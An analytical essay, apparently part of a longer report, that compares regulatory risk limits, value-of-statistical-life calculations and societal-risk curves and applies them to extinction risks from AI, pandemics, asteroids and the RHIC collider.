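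OSHA might have met the test if it had been willing to estimate. An industry witness had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half of Stevens's one in a thousand. But OSHA rejected the witness's method and insisted that it could not quantify the benefits precisely. In 1987 it reissued the limit of 1 part per million with a finding of significant risk, estimating that a career spent at 10 parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, about 190 times the industry's figure.

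The test can also block a rule. In 1985, according to a later Department of Justice brief, the Labor Department found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower dust limits in cottonseed oil mills, although the medical experts unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health.

The decision interprets one statute about workplaces. If a similar test applied to global catastrophes, the 1% risk per decade that Shulman and Thornley estimate would reach one in a thousand within a year. The harder question would be whether published guesses about catastrophe meet the U.S. Supreme Court plurality's standard for evidence, which allowed OSHA to err on the side of caution as long as reputable scientific thought supported its assumptions.

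### Extinction risk and the limits on buildings and aircraft

A common argument holds that a risk must be intolerable if other industries are not allowed to run far smaller ones. Russell made a version of it in New Delhi when he complained that AI companies run risks millions of times larger than a reactor is allowed to. Another benchmark comes from ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for structural loads. Leaving aside earthquakes and other extraordinary events, it aims for a yearly chance of less than one in a million that an ordinary building will suffer a sudden failure that spreads through the structure.

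These comparisons usually set a person's risk against the frequency of an event, and the result depends heavily on which event is chosen. The American benchmark for damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times laxer than the 1 in 10 million that Russell quoted. In 1992 HSE claimed only that the chance of a large release of radioactivity from a modern British nuclear station was significantly lower than 1 in 100,000 a year.

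A fairer comparison uses the British limit on individual risk. Ord's 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century is about 1 in 950 per year if it is spread evenly. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would also be each person's yearly risk. It is about ten times the limit for the public. That excess is much smaller than the factor of millions in Russell's comparison, but it still puts AI in the band that the regulator refuses to allow. The limit corresponds to a 1% chance of extinction per century. Someone who thinks the chance is lower than that could call the risk tolerable, though developers would still have to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. Only someone who thinks the chance is below about 1 in 10,000 per century could call the risk broadly acceptable.

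Even this comparison needs adjusting, because the British limit applies to each plant separately. If ten AI companies contributed equally to a yearly risk of 1 in 950, each would contribute about 1 in 9,500, and a slightly safer company would comply with the limit. Separate limits work tolerably well for chemical plants because few people live beside ten of them. But everyone would be exposed to the risk from every AI company, so a limit for AI would have to cover the companies' combined risk.

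If the estimates are roughly right, the argument shows that governments treat similar risks very differently. One reply is that they already do this with ordinary hazards. Among the regulations Thomas lists, the yearly risk before regulation ranged from 18 in 10,000, for workers exposed to arsenic, to 2.2 in 100 million, for air passengers without emergency floor lighting, a roughly 80,000-fold difference. But a risk of 1 in 950 is close to the arsenic figure, so even a critic who would drop the floor lighting rules has to explain why AI is exempt.

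The argument leaves out the benefits. HSE defines tolerating a risk as living with it to secure certain benefits, and observes that a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying doesn't deter a woman who wants a child. Doctors likewise give cancer patients drugs that are far more dangerous than a factory is allowed to be to its neighbours. Advanced AI might save lives by speeding up medicine, and the limits for reactors and aircraft don't account for that benefit. But a yearly risk of 1 in 950 across 8 billion people is about 8.4 million expected deaths a year, and roughly 62 million people die each year from all causes. Counting only the deaths of people now alive, AI would have to prevent about one death in seven to offset that risk, and these would have to be deaths that safer or slower development could not prevent.

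The comparison also leaves out how hard the limits are to meet. Aircraft manufacturers can meet the standard for catastrophic failures by fitting backup systems, and the British regulator adopted 1 in 100,000 for new reactors partly because new reactors could achieve it. No AI developer has an accepted way to show that its systems keep the risk of extinction below 1 in 10,000 a year, so that limit might amount to a ban. A ban could still be the right policy, but the strictness of aircraft rules is not evidence that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

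The estimates are also made in different ways. Aircraft engineers can often use the failure rates of parts that have been in service for years, but the FAA generally considers a calculation insufficient on its own and separately requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. Estimates of cancer risk are often deliberately pessimistic. The Open University's teaching material on communicating risk says that a one-in-a-million estimate is an upper bound, and that the actual risk is probably lower and could be zero. The percentages for AI are mostly personal judgements of what is likely. Replacing them with pessimistic bounds would make them higher, so this difference doesn't help the companies. A more serious problem is that a guess of 10% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to bring the risk down to the British limit.

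Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a limit to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may proceed. Aviation has a precedent for this too. The FAA exempts emergency lighting from its probability requirement because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

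## Putting a price on small risks, from car safety to global catastrophe

A risk limit determines when a company must add precautions, but regulators can't use it to judge how much a further reduction in risk is worth. To weigh a precaution against its cost, they need to express its benefit in money. American agencies use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the total amount people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death.

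Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people. On average it would prevent one death among them, though nobody could say whose. If each person would pay $1,420 for it, the VSL is what one person would pay divided by the reduction in that person's risk:

$1,420 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.2 million.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) explains how its analysts should calculate this value. The department currently uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, and has raised the figure in line with prices and incomes.

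Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk, or they can watch what people do. Shulman and Thornley mention purchases of bike helmets and smoke alarms, and the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs such as servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European agencies rely mainly on surveys. The $14.2 million figure describes how people trade money against small changes in risk, and doesn't show that anyone would agree to die for that sum.

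The benefit of a precaution is then

Δp × N × VSL ÷ (1 + r)^t,

where Δp is the reduction in each person's risk, N is the number of people, r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years before the benefit arrives. The precaution passes the test if this is at least as large as its cost, discounted in the same way.

### Rear-view cameras

The rear-view camera rule that Thomas criticised failed the test. When NHTSA issued the final version in 2014, it estimated the cost at $546 million to $620 million a year. Carmakers were already fitting cameras to many models, so the agency expected the rule itself to prevent only 13 to 15 deaths a year. At $9.1 million per death, preventing 15 deaths is worth about $137 million. Even with prevented injuries and car damage included, the benefits that NHTSA could price were smaller than the cost.

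NHTSA issued the rule anyway. Congress had ordered it to act in 2008, in a law named after a two-year-old killed by a reversing car, and the agency argued that its calculations did not account for the fact that many victims were small children and the driver was often a relative. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that did account for age, valuing children's lives at twice the adult rate, but according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, it returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026.

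### American guidance since 2025

The White House budget office tells agencies how to do these calculations in Circular A-4, which the Biden administration revised in 2023. The revision replaced discount rates of 3% and 7% with a single rate of 2%, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental advocacy group EDGI. The rate was lower for effects in the distant future, and the National Law Review reported that it fell to 1.1% for those between 2164 and 2172.

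The budget office undid the revision in February 2025 on President Trump's orders and restored the 2003 version, with its 3% and 7% rates (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In April, the office's director also restored the 1992 version of the separate guidance on federal spending programmes. That version uses 7% as its standard rate for public investments (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). As of late June 2026, the White House list of budget-office memoranda contained no newer version of Circular A-4.

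The choice of discount rate matters much more over a century than over ten years. Preventing a death ten years from now is worth $11.6 million today at 2% and $7.2 million at 7%. If the death is a hundred years away, preventing it is worth about $2 million at 2% but only $16,000 at 7%. The 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when the effects fall on later generations.

EPA made a bigger change in January 2026, when it stopped putting a monetary value on the deaths and illnesses caused by fine particles and ozone. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes EPA as explaining that its earlier practices often gave the public "false precision and confidence". EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said the agency would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits. However, Health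 Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* found no analysis of health benefits in the first rule to use the new approach. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's system for pricing health risks, told the Associated Press that a zero value for expected lives saved was unprecedented (Carrier Management, 2026).

That first rule limits nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, from new gas turbines. EPA (2026) estimated that its stricter limits for some turbines would cost $19.4 million over eight years, discounted at 3%. At the Department of Transportation's VSL, preventing two deaths would justify that cost, even if the limits prevented no illness. The rule also relaxes the limit for some large, efficient turbines, which saves their operators $53 million to $106 million, or the value of preventing roughly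 four to seven deaths. By 2032 these turbines would emit 282 to 563 extra tons a year. EPA didn't estimate how many people the extra pollution would kill, so its analysis doesn't show whether the relaxation passes the test. EPA also counted the fuel savings over each turbine's thirty-year life but reported the emissions only up to 2032.

### A $400 billion programme against catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley apply the test to a programme that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and they count only American lives.

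| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in each American's risk | 0.1 point × 5/9 | about 0.055 points |
| Expected American deaths prevented | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came at once | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if it came after ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |

So the programme passes by a wide margin, even though they chose inputs unfavourable to it. The $7 million was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, and 7% was the highest discount rate in use. Using the department's current figure of $14.2 million would raise the benefit to about $1.3 trillion. They also calculate that Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and those years alone are worth $517 billion.

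The calculation hardly depends on their earlier estimate that the risk of such a catastrophe is about 1.85% per decade. That figure matters only because it makes a reduction of 0.1 points look modest, at about a twentieth of the risk. The programme would break even at

0.1 × 400 ÷ 646 ≈ 0.06 points,

or about a thirtieth of the risk. Shulman and Thornley admit that most of the danger from AI and pandemics may lie beyond this decade. If this decade's risk were only a fifth of their estimate, the programme would have to remove a sixth of it to break even.

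Treating the programme as a single package also hides large differences between its parts. The itemised costs come to $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics. Most of the pandemic cost comes from the Biden administration's 2023 budget request and a proposed network for detecting new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Nuclear risk and AI get up to $10 billion each. By the same arithmetic, the AI money would be well spent if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000, a tiny fraction of the 1% per decade implied by Ord's estimate for AI. The pandemic measures would have to lower the risk by 0.046 percentage points, or about 15% of the roughly 0.3% per decade implied by Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics.

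Shulman and Thornley also defend the pandemic measures without relying on such extreme events. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent a fifth of them. This target is demanding too, but there is at least some historical evidence of how often such pandemics happen.

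The weakest point is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it with a thought experiment that only restates it. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, differing in whatever we are uncertain about, and suggest that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. NHTSA can compare belted and unbelted people in real crashes, whereas no one has seen AI safety research avert a catastrophe, and Shulman and Thornley note that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do. Precautions can also achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects. In one of Shulman and Thornley's examples, safer laboratories and better detection would each halve a 1% risk if adopted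 alone, but the second to be adopted would remove only another quarter of a point.

The benefits would be vastly larger if Shulman and Thornley counted the people who might live in the future. They leave them out partly because counting them would demand too much of governments. If the loss of all future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should accept extreme costs for minuscule reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to abandon any technology that adds slightly to the danger, or maintain sealed refuges whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut programmes like Social Security. Voters would reject such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think they would be entitled to. They would count concern for the future only as far as citizens are willing to pay for it. If Americans were willing to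 pay $5 a year each for refuges, for instance, they would fund $1.65 billion of them annually.

### A 1% risk of death from AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, asks the same question about AI alone and reaches far larger sums. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins with the usual American value of about $10 million per life. A 1% chance of death is then worth

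0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

to the average person, which is more than a year of GDP per head, about $85,000. People would be paying to protect perhaps forty years of life, so Jones spreads the sum over the period before the danger arrives. If that is one or two decades, it comes to something like 5 to 10% of income a year, before any allowance for how well the money works.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans responded by reducing their economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP, so a larger risk might justify a similar sacrifice. But they gave up that income only briefly, and Jones concedes that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. The comparison shows that people will make big sacrifices when a danger is already killing people around them, but it is weaker evidence of what they would pay every year to prevent something that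 has never happened.

Jones then builds a model that accounts for how effective the spending is. In it, a typical person has a fixed income and can spend part of it to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a period. In the baseline case, the period is ten years and the risk is 1%. Half of that risk would remain however much people spent, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, or about $4.6 trillion for the United States, compared with the $40 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley propose.

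The recommendation changes a lot with the inputs. It falls to 5.9% of GDP if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%. Valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. But it was zero in a third of them, generally because the risk was small and hard to reduce. With the other baseline values unchanged, a risk of 0.1% would be too small to justify any spending.

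These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. In the baseline case, each person gives up 15.8% of income for ten years, or 1.58 years' income. The model treats consumption of $56,000 a year as income, so this comes to about $88,000. In return, the risk of extinction falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so people would pay far more than the protection is worth to them.

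The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model counts ten years of benefit from the spending but only one year of its cost. With that corrected, the risk in the ten-year baseline must be ten times higher to justify the same spending. Spending 15.8% of GDP would be right for a risk of 10%, and at 1% the best amount would be zero. The simulations use the same equation, so they have the same problem. Jones's broader conclusion may still hold for people who think the danger is greater than 1%. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and at 5% the best amount in the corrected model would still be about 8% of GDP a year. A smaller budget for unusually effective measures could also pass the test at a much lower risk, as Shulman and Thornley's AI budget does.

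### What governments spend on asteroids

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a discussion of Jones's paper, the Yale economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly against the risk from AI. But she doubts that the value of a statistical life describes what governments will pay to prevent extinction. She tests this on asteroids, which also threaten everyone. A government that deflects one protects people in other countries as well as its own citizens.

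She puts the chance of an asteroid collision fatal to the United States, or a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million per year. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid, and Chevalier guesses that its planetary defence work has halved the danger at a cost of about $3 billion. Over ten years, that would reduce each American's risk by 1.2 in 100,000 and prevent about 4,100 expected deaths in a population of 340 million, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark for a death ten years away is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

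Chevalier's estimate of the danger combines two kinds of asteroid collision. One could bring down civilisation and has a yearly chance of about 1 in 700,000. The other would destroy a city and has a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000, with a 2% chance of hitting the United States. She then multiplies the combined probability by the whole population, although an asteroid that destroys one city would not kill 340 million people. Leaving out the city-destroying asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million per life, which is still far below the benchmark.

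The low figure is harder to interpret. Someone who pays $20 for a smoke alarm may value it at much more, and Congress may likewise have found a cheap way to save lives. Chevalier therefore has to assume that NASA could have bought more protection at the same price. If so, the government chose to spend far less than the VSL test would justify. She grants that diminishing returns or continuing costs would raise the implied value, but thinks spending would probably still be low. Lack of public support may not be the reason, since 60% of Americans surveyed in 2023 called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA. She suggests that people may not know how much protection to demand when the probabilities are so small, and that this would be worse for AI, where even experts disagree.

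Another possible explanation is that each country leaves the work to others. When Americans stayed at home during the pandemic, they mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a government that prevents extinction also protects people in countries that paid nothing. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to the United States but only about $10 billion to a country of 5 million people with the same incomes, which would gain most by letting the Americans pay. Shulman and Thornley see an opportunity in this, because countries that shared the cost could afford a $1 trillion programme that none would fund alone. The record on asteroids is discouraging, since Chevalier finds that the United States and Europe do nearly all the spending, and even they spend far less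 than their own values of life would justify.

### Large risks, and several at once

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000 a year, and it becomes unreliable for large ones. A VSL of $14.2 million implies that a person would pay $7.1 million to avoid a 50% chance of death, but hardly anyone has that much. Because people's money is limited, the amount they can pay for safety levels off as the risk grows, and a VSL based on small risks overstates it. Such a VSL also understates the compensation people would demand if someone else wanted to impose a large risk on them. Many people would accept $1,420 for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but no sum would persuade most of them to accept certain death.

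This is a fair objection to a calculation that values a 1% risk at $100,000 per person, which most people could pay only over many years. The objection is weak against Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because their programme lowers each American's risk by only about 0.055 percentage points over a decade, or 1 in 18,000 a year. Economists measure the VSL using risks of about that size. Chevalier's other doubt applies to both calculations, since both assume that the loss of everyone equals the sum of the individual deaths.

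Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several catastrophes can go wrong by testing each precaution separately, even if every test is correct. Paying for one precaution leaves people poorer, so each further expense hurts more.

Suppose a society faces two unrelated threats. It would permanently give up 20% of its consumption to remove either one, and removing either costs 18%, so each precaution is worthwhile on its own. Suppose also, as Jones does, that halving a person's income makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. By Martin and Pindyck's formula, removing both threats is then worth 33% of consumption, not 40%. Once the society has spent 18% to remove one threat, removing the other would cost 18% of the remaining 82%, or another 14.8 percentage points, but would add only 13.3 points of benefit. The society should therefore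 remove only one of them.

Separate tests are accurate enough when the costs and benefits are small compared with the economy. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about 0.14% of American GDP a year, so paying for it would barely affect what the country could afford to do about asteroids or climate change. Jones's recommendations are large enough to make separate tests seriously unreliable. A government that found it justified to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing AI risk couldn't run the same calculation for pandemics and nuclear war and then add up the answers.

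### From a spending programme to a mandate

Publicly funded safety research costs taxpayers money but leaves companies free to build what they like. A mandate may cost the government very little, but it can delay or prevent a technology that would have benefited people. A fair assessment of a mandate has to include those lost benefits as well as the cost of compliance. Neither Shulman and Thornley's programme nor Jones's spending model does this, because both assume that development continues.

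Jones examined that choice in two earlier papers, which he summarises in the 2025 one. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he argued that people value safety more as they get richer. A second car adds little to the life of someone who already has one, but that person would lose more by dying than someone poor would. A rich society may therefore do best to slow or even stop the development of dangerous technologies.

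In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks what risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. Higher incomes alone justify only a small risk if the benefit of extra money falls quickly as people get richer. But Jones found that quite large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, because people are trading one risk of death against another. For example, someone with 40 years left to live might have 80 with the new technology. Counting only years of life, that person would break even at a 50% chance of immediate death, since half of 80 is 40.

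That comparison assumes that people must take the technology now or never have it, but most proposed mandates would only delay it. If AI would prevent a tenth of the world's 62 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would mean 6.2 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. A year of safety work could plausibly do that if the risk is 10%, but not if the whole risk is 0.05%. So two people who agree on the value of a life and on what AI would do for medicine can still disagree about a mandate because they estimate the risk differently. This calculation counts every death equally, which favours the technology, because people who die in an ordinary year are on average much older than the population and have fewer years to lose.

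Jones is certain that the market will go wrong without government intervention, because AI companies impose much of the risk on other people. He raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would slow development a little without banning any product.

Chevalier points out that other countries' responses could also offset part of a national restriction's effect. If the United States limited AI development, other countries might take more risks to capture the profits, especially poorer ones with more to gain from quick growth. The cost-benefit test includes only the reduction in risk that remains after they respond, which could be much smaller than the reduction from American companies alone.

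## When everyone could die in the same event

A limit on individual risk and a value of a statistical life are both based on one person's chance of dying, regardless of how many other people would die in the same accident. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a fault that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone each year. If the maker sells 1,000 of these cars, the fault will kill one person a century on average. If it sells 10 million, the fault will kill about 100 people a year, although each owner's risk is the same.

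Counting expected deaths shows that difference, but it gives the same result for 8,000 scattered deaths every year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance that all 8 billion people die together. A Dutch committee on flood defences proposed a measure that distinguishes them by adding three times the standard deviation to the expected number of deaths per year. The scattered hazard scores 8,000 + 3 × 89, or about 8,270, and the shared hazard scores 8,000 + 3 × 8 million, or about 24 million. The multiplier of three reflects only the committee's view of how much extra weight large accidents deserve.

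### Limits on the death toll

Regulators more often use a graph called an FN-curve. For each number of deaths N, it shows the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and a plant whose curve rises above the line at any point has too much societal risk.

Britain's line starts from a single point set by HSE, which regards an industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements and Parliament had discussed the reports. Like the limit for workers, the figure is based on a risk that people already tolerated.

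Suppose a chemical plant has 5,000 neighbours and could have two serious accidents: a fire that would kill 60 of them, with a chance of 1 in 8,000 per year, and a gas release that would kill 200, with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The average neighbour's risk of death is about 1 in 180,000 per year, well within the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. But accidents with at least 50 deaths have a combined frequency of

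1/8,000 + 1/10,000 = 1/4,400 per year (rounded),

so the plant fails the limit on societal risk, even though either accident alone would have passed. HSE says that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite", and that concern about large accidents often matters far more.

The Dutch line is much stricter. At the same plant, it would allow accidents with 100 or more deaths only once in 10 million years, and the gas release alone is a thousand times more frequent than that. The formula for the line is

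F(N) ≤ 0.001 ÷ N²,

so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls a line of this steepness risk-averse. On a risk-neutral line, ten times the deaths would require only a tenth of the frequency. HSE used a risk-neutral line when it extended the British point to other death tolls, in guidance on chemical sites that it has since withdrawn. The guidance noted that recent research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight by formula.

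Neither line is an absolute ban. The withdrawn British guidance told inspectors not to enforce reductions where the risk was purely societal. Dutch officials may approve a plant above their line if they can justify it, and the national government has moved away from the curve altogether. NIPV's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch institute for public safety, reports an evaluation that found FN-curves did not match well with how officials and citizens think about risk. South Holland, a crowded and heavily industrial province, kept the calculation for its own permits. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023) describes the line as a reference value for deciding whether a development is acceptable.

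American rocket launches must meet two numerical safety limits. Under *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a launch may not give any member of the public more than a 1 in 1 million chance of becoming a casualty (being killed or seriously injured). The expected number of casualties among the whole public may not exceed 1 in 10,000. If everyone under the flight path faced the maximum individual risk, a launch could therefore expose only 100 people. A launch that gave each of 1,000 people a 1 in 2 million chance would meet the individual limit but exceed the collective limit fivefold. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommends the same two limits, partly so that the public can expect many years without a casualty.

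A cap on expected casualties treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting one person and a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting 1,000 people as equal. The launch rule has a separate requirement for accidents that could hit many people. An operator can install a system that aborts a failing flight, or demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough. Otherwise the operator must show that any foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. That calculation assumes the failure has happened, so the operator can't meet the limit by arguing that the failure is unlikely.

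### The collider at Brookhaven

Public fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven arose in 1999, the year before it started up. The physicist Frank Wilczek called one of the feared disasters "not plausible", but according to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his comments only brought more questions from journalists. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to report on the danger, and a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also examined it.

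The main fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. For a disaster to happen, stable strange matter would have to exist, some lumps of it would have to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to produce one. The lump would then have to survive slowing down and absorb nuclei until it consumed the Earth. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm. Kent accepted physicists' theoretical arguments against the first three conditions as generally convincing.

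But theory alone did not satisfy everyone when the danger was this large. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson wrote that the word "unlikely", "however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough". Both groups therefore looked for evidence from similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays have caused such collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The Brookhaven committee used the Moon's survival to derive upper bounds on the chance that ten years of RHIC would destroy the Earth. In the final version of its report, these ran from 1 in 100,000 on the most pessimistic assumptions to 2 in 100 billion on the most favourable. The CERN group used the observed rate of supernovae to reach its bound of 2 in 100 million.

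The committee's first version had weaker bounds, of which the worst was about 1 in 10,000, and described even that as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In a note he added in 2015, Kent suggested how such capable physicists came to write this. On their most pessimistic assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving that would be e^−10,000, which is zero for all practical purposes. But nobody feared that RHIC was certain to destroy the Earth. If its chance of doing so is *p*, the Moon's chance of survival is

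e^(−10,000 × p),

and when *p* is 1 in 10,000, this is e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival is powerful evidence against a certain catastrophe and hardly any evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

The CERN group made a similar mistake when it wrote that its bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. Over those 50 million decades, a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade would add up to about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

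Kent's calculation of up to 120 expected deaths assumed that the CERN bound was correct. The committee's weakest final bound would allow 60,000 expected deaths, and its strongest about one-eighth of a death. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply such a bound by the world's population. His objection is fair if the result is read as a forecast. The bounds are high partly because the experiment has occurred naturally only a limited number of times, and they would be just as high if strangelets did not exist. Kent agreed that if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero.

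He was asking whether the bound was reassuring *on its own*. His test is to suppose we knew that the true probability equaled the bound, and ask whether the experiment should still go ahead. If not, its defenders need a further argument. The multiplication is sensible for judging whether the bound is enough by itself.

The Brookhaven committee also argued that theory alone "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. After Kent's criticism, it withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent thought this reply was scientifically adequate and perhaps right, but different from the case the laboratory had made to the public. As he understood it, the government had authorised the collider partly because of the original report, and in 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to that version. The committee could not simply combine the theoretical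 argument with the bounds, because the bounds also depended on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets behave. Kent's earlier *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high in an argument meant to exclude a global catastrophe.

RHIC started up in 2000 without destroying the Earth. This doesn't help in judging the dispute, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the risk had been 2 in 100 million.

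### From one person's risk to everyone's

Kent also asked what limit on extinction would be consistent with existing policy. He took his benchmark from the National Radiological Protection Board, the body that then advised on radiation safety in Britain. Its 1992 guidance on burying nuclear waste said that operators should keep working to reduce the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million per year. This applied to the people most exposed to the site, typically between a few and a few hundred. He reasoned in three steps:

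1. Policy does not accept more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people.
2. That amounts to 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year.
3. An event that would kill 6 billion people must therefore have a yearly probability below 5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (6 × 10⁹), or about 10⁻¹⁵, which is one in a quadrillion.

He then added the people who would never be born. If a population of 10 billion, each living for a century, could last for the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable, extinction would cost

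10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives.

That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²² per year.

The step from a single person to five is doubtful. The Board's figure was a risk to each member of the exposed group, and it was the same for a group of three as for a group of three hundred. If Kent had assumed 300 deaths, his method would have given about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, some sixty times higher. And if the figure limits only each person's own risk, it allows a one-in-a-million chance of extinction every year, which is nine orders of magnitude above his actual answer, because each person's risk would still be one in a million.

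This purely individual reading makes some sense from one person's point of view. TU Delft calculates that an extra one-in-a-million risk every year shortens a person's life by about a day on average. But for a population of 8 billion, the same reading would permit a single waste site to cause 8,000 expected deaths a year. The Board didn't need to choose between the readings, since a waste site seriously endangers only a few people. So its guidance doesn't imply 10⁻¹⁵, but it doesn't support 10⁻⁶ as a limit on extinction either.

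Rules that do limit total harm are a better starting point. The table extends each rule to an event that kills 8 billion people, alongside the figures Kent derived from the radiation guidance.

| Standard | What it covers | Implied limit on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit, taken alone | 1 in a million per person per year | 10⁻⁶ per year |
| British criterion, on a risk-neutral line | 50 or more deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year | about 10⁻¹² per year |
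| US launch rule | 1 in 10,000 expected casualties | about 10⁻¹⁴ per launch |
| Kent, present lives only | 5 deaths at 1 in a million per year | about 10⁻¹⁵ per year |
| Kent, with future lives | the same, for 10¹⁷ lives | about 10⁻²² per year |
| Dutch line | 1,000 or more deaths at 1 in a billion per year | about 10⁻²³ per year |

No regulator proposed any of these extensions. HSE warns that its criterion may not hold even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. Still, Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ is no longer an outlier once a rule counts total deaths. The bigger uncertainty is how much extra weight large accidents deserve. The British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of about a thousand at 100 deaths and by nearly a hundred billion at 8 billion deaths, mostly because the Dutch line is steeper. The Dutch line excludes future lives but is still stricter than Kent's limit that includes them.

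### The benefits of the experiment, and the asteroid test

Kent's limits take no account of what people might gain from the experiment, an objection he called partly fair. But he thought it did not undermine the figure of 120 deaths, because he was confident that the government would have refused to authorise RHIC, despite its benefits, if the collider were certain to kill 120 members of the public. He guessed, without survey data, that most people would accept fewer than ten such deaths. He is probably right about RHIC. Governments build roads on which they know people will die, but drivers get far more from a road than the public gets from a physics experiment.

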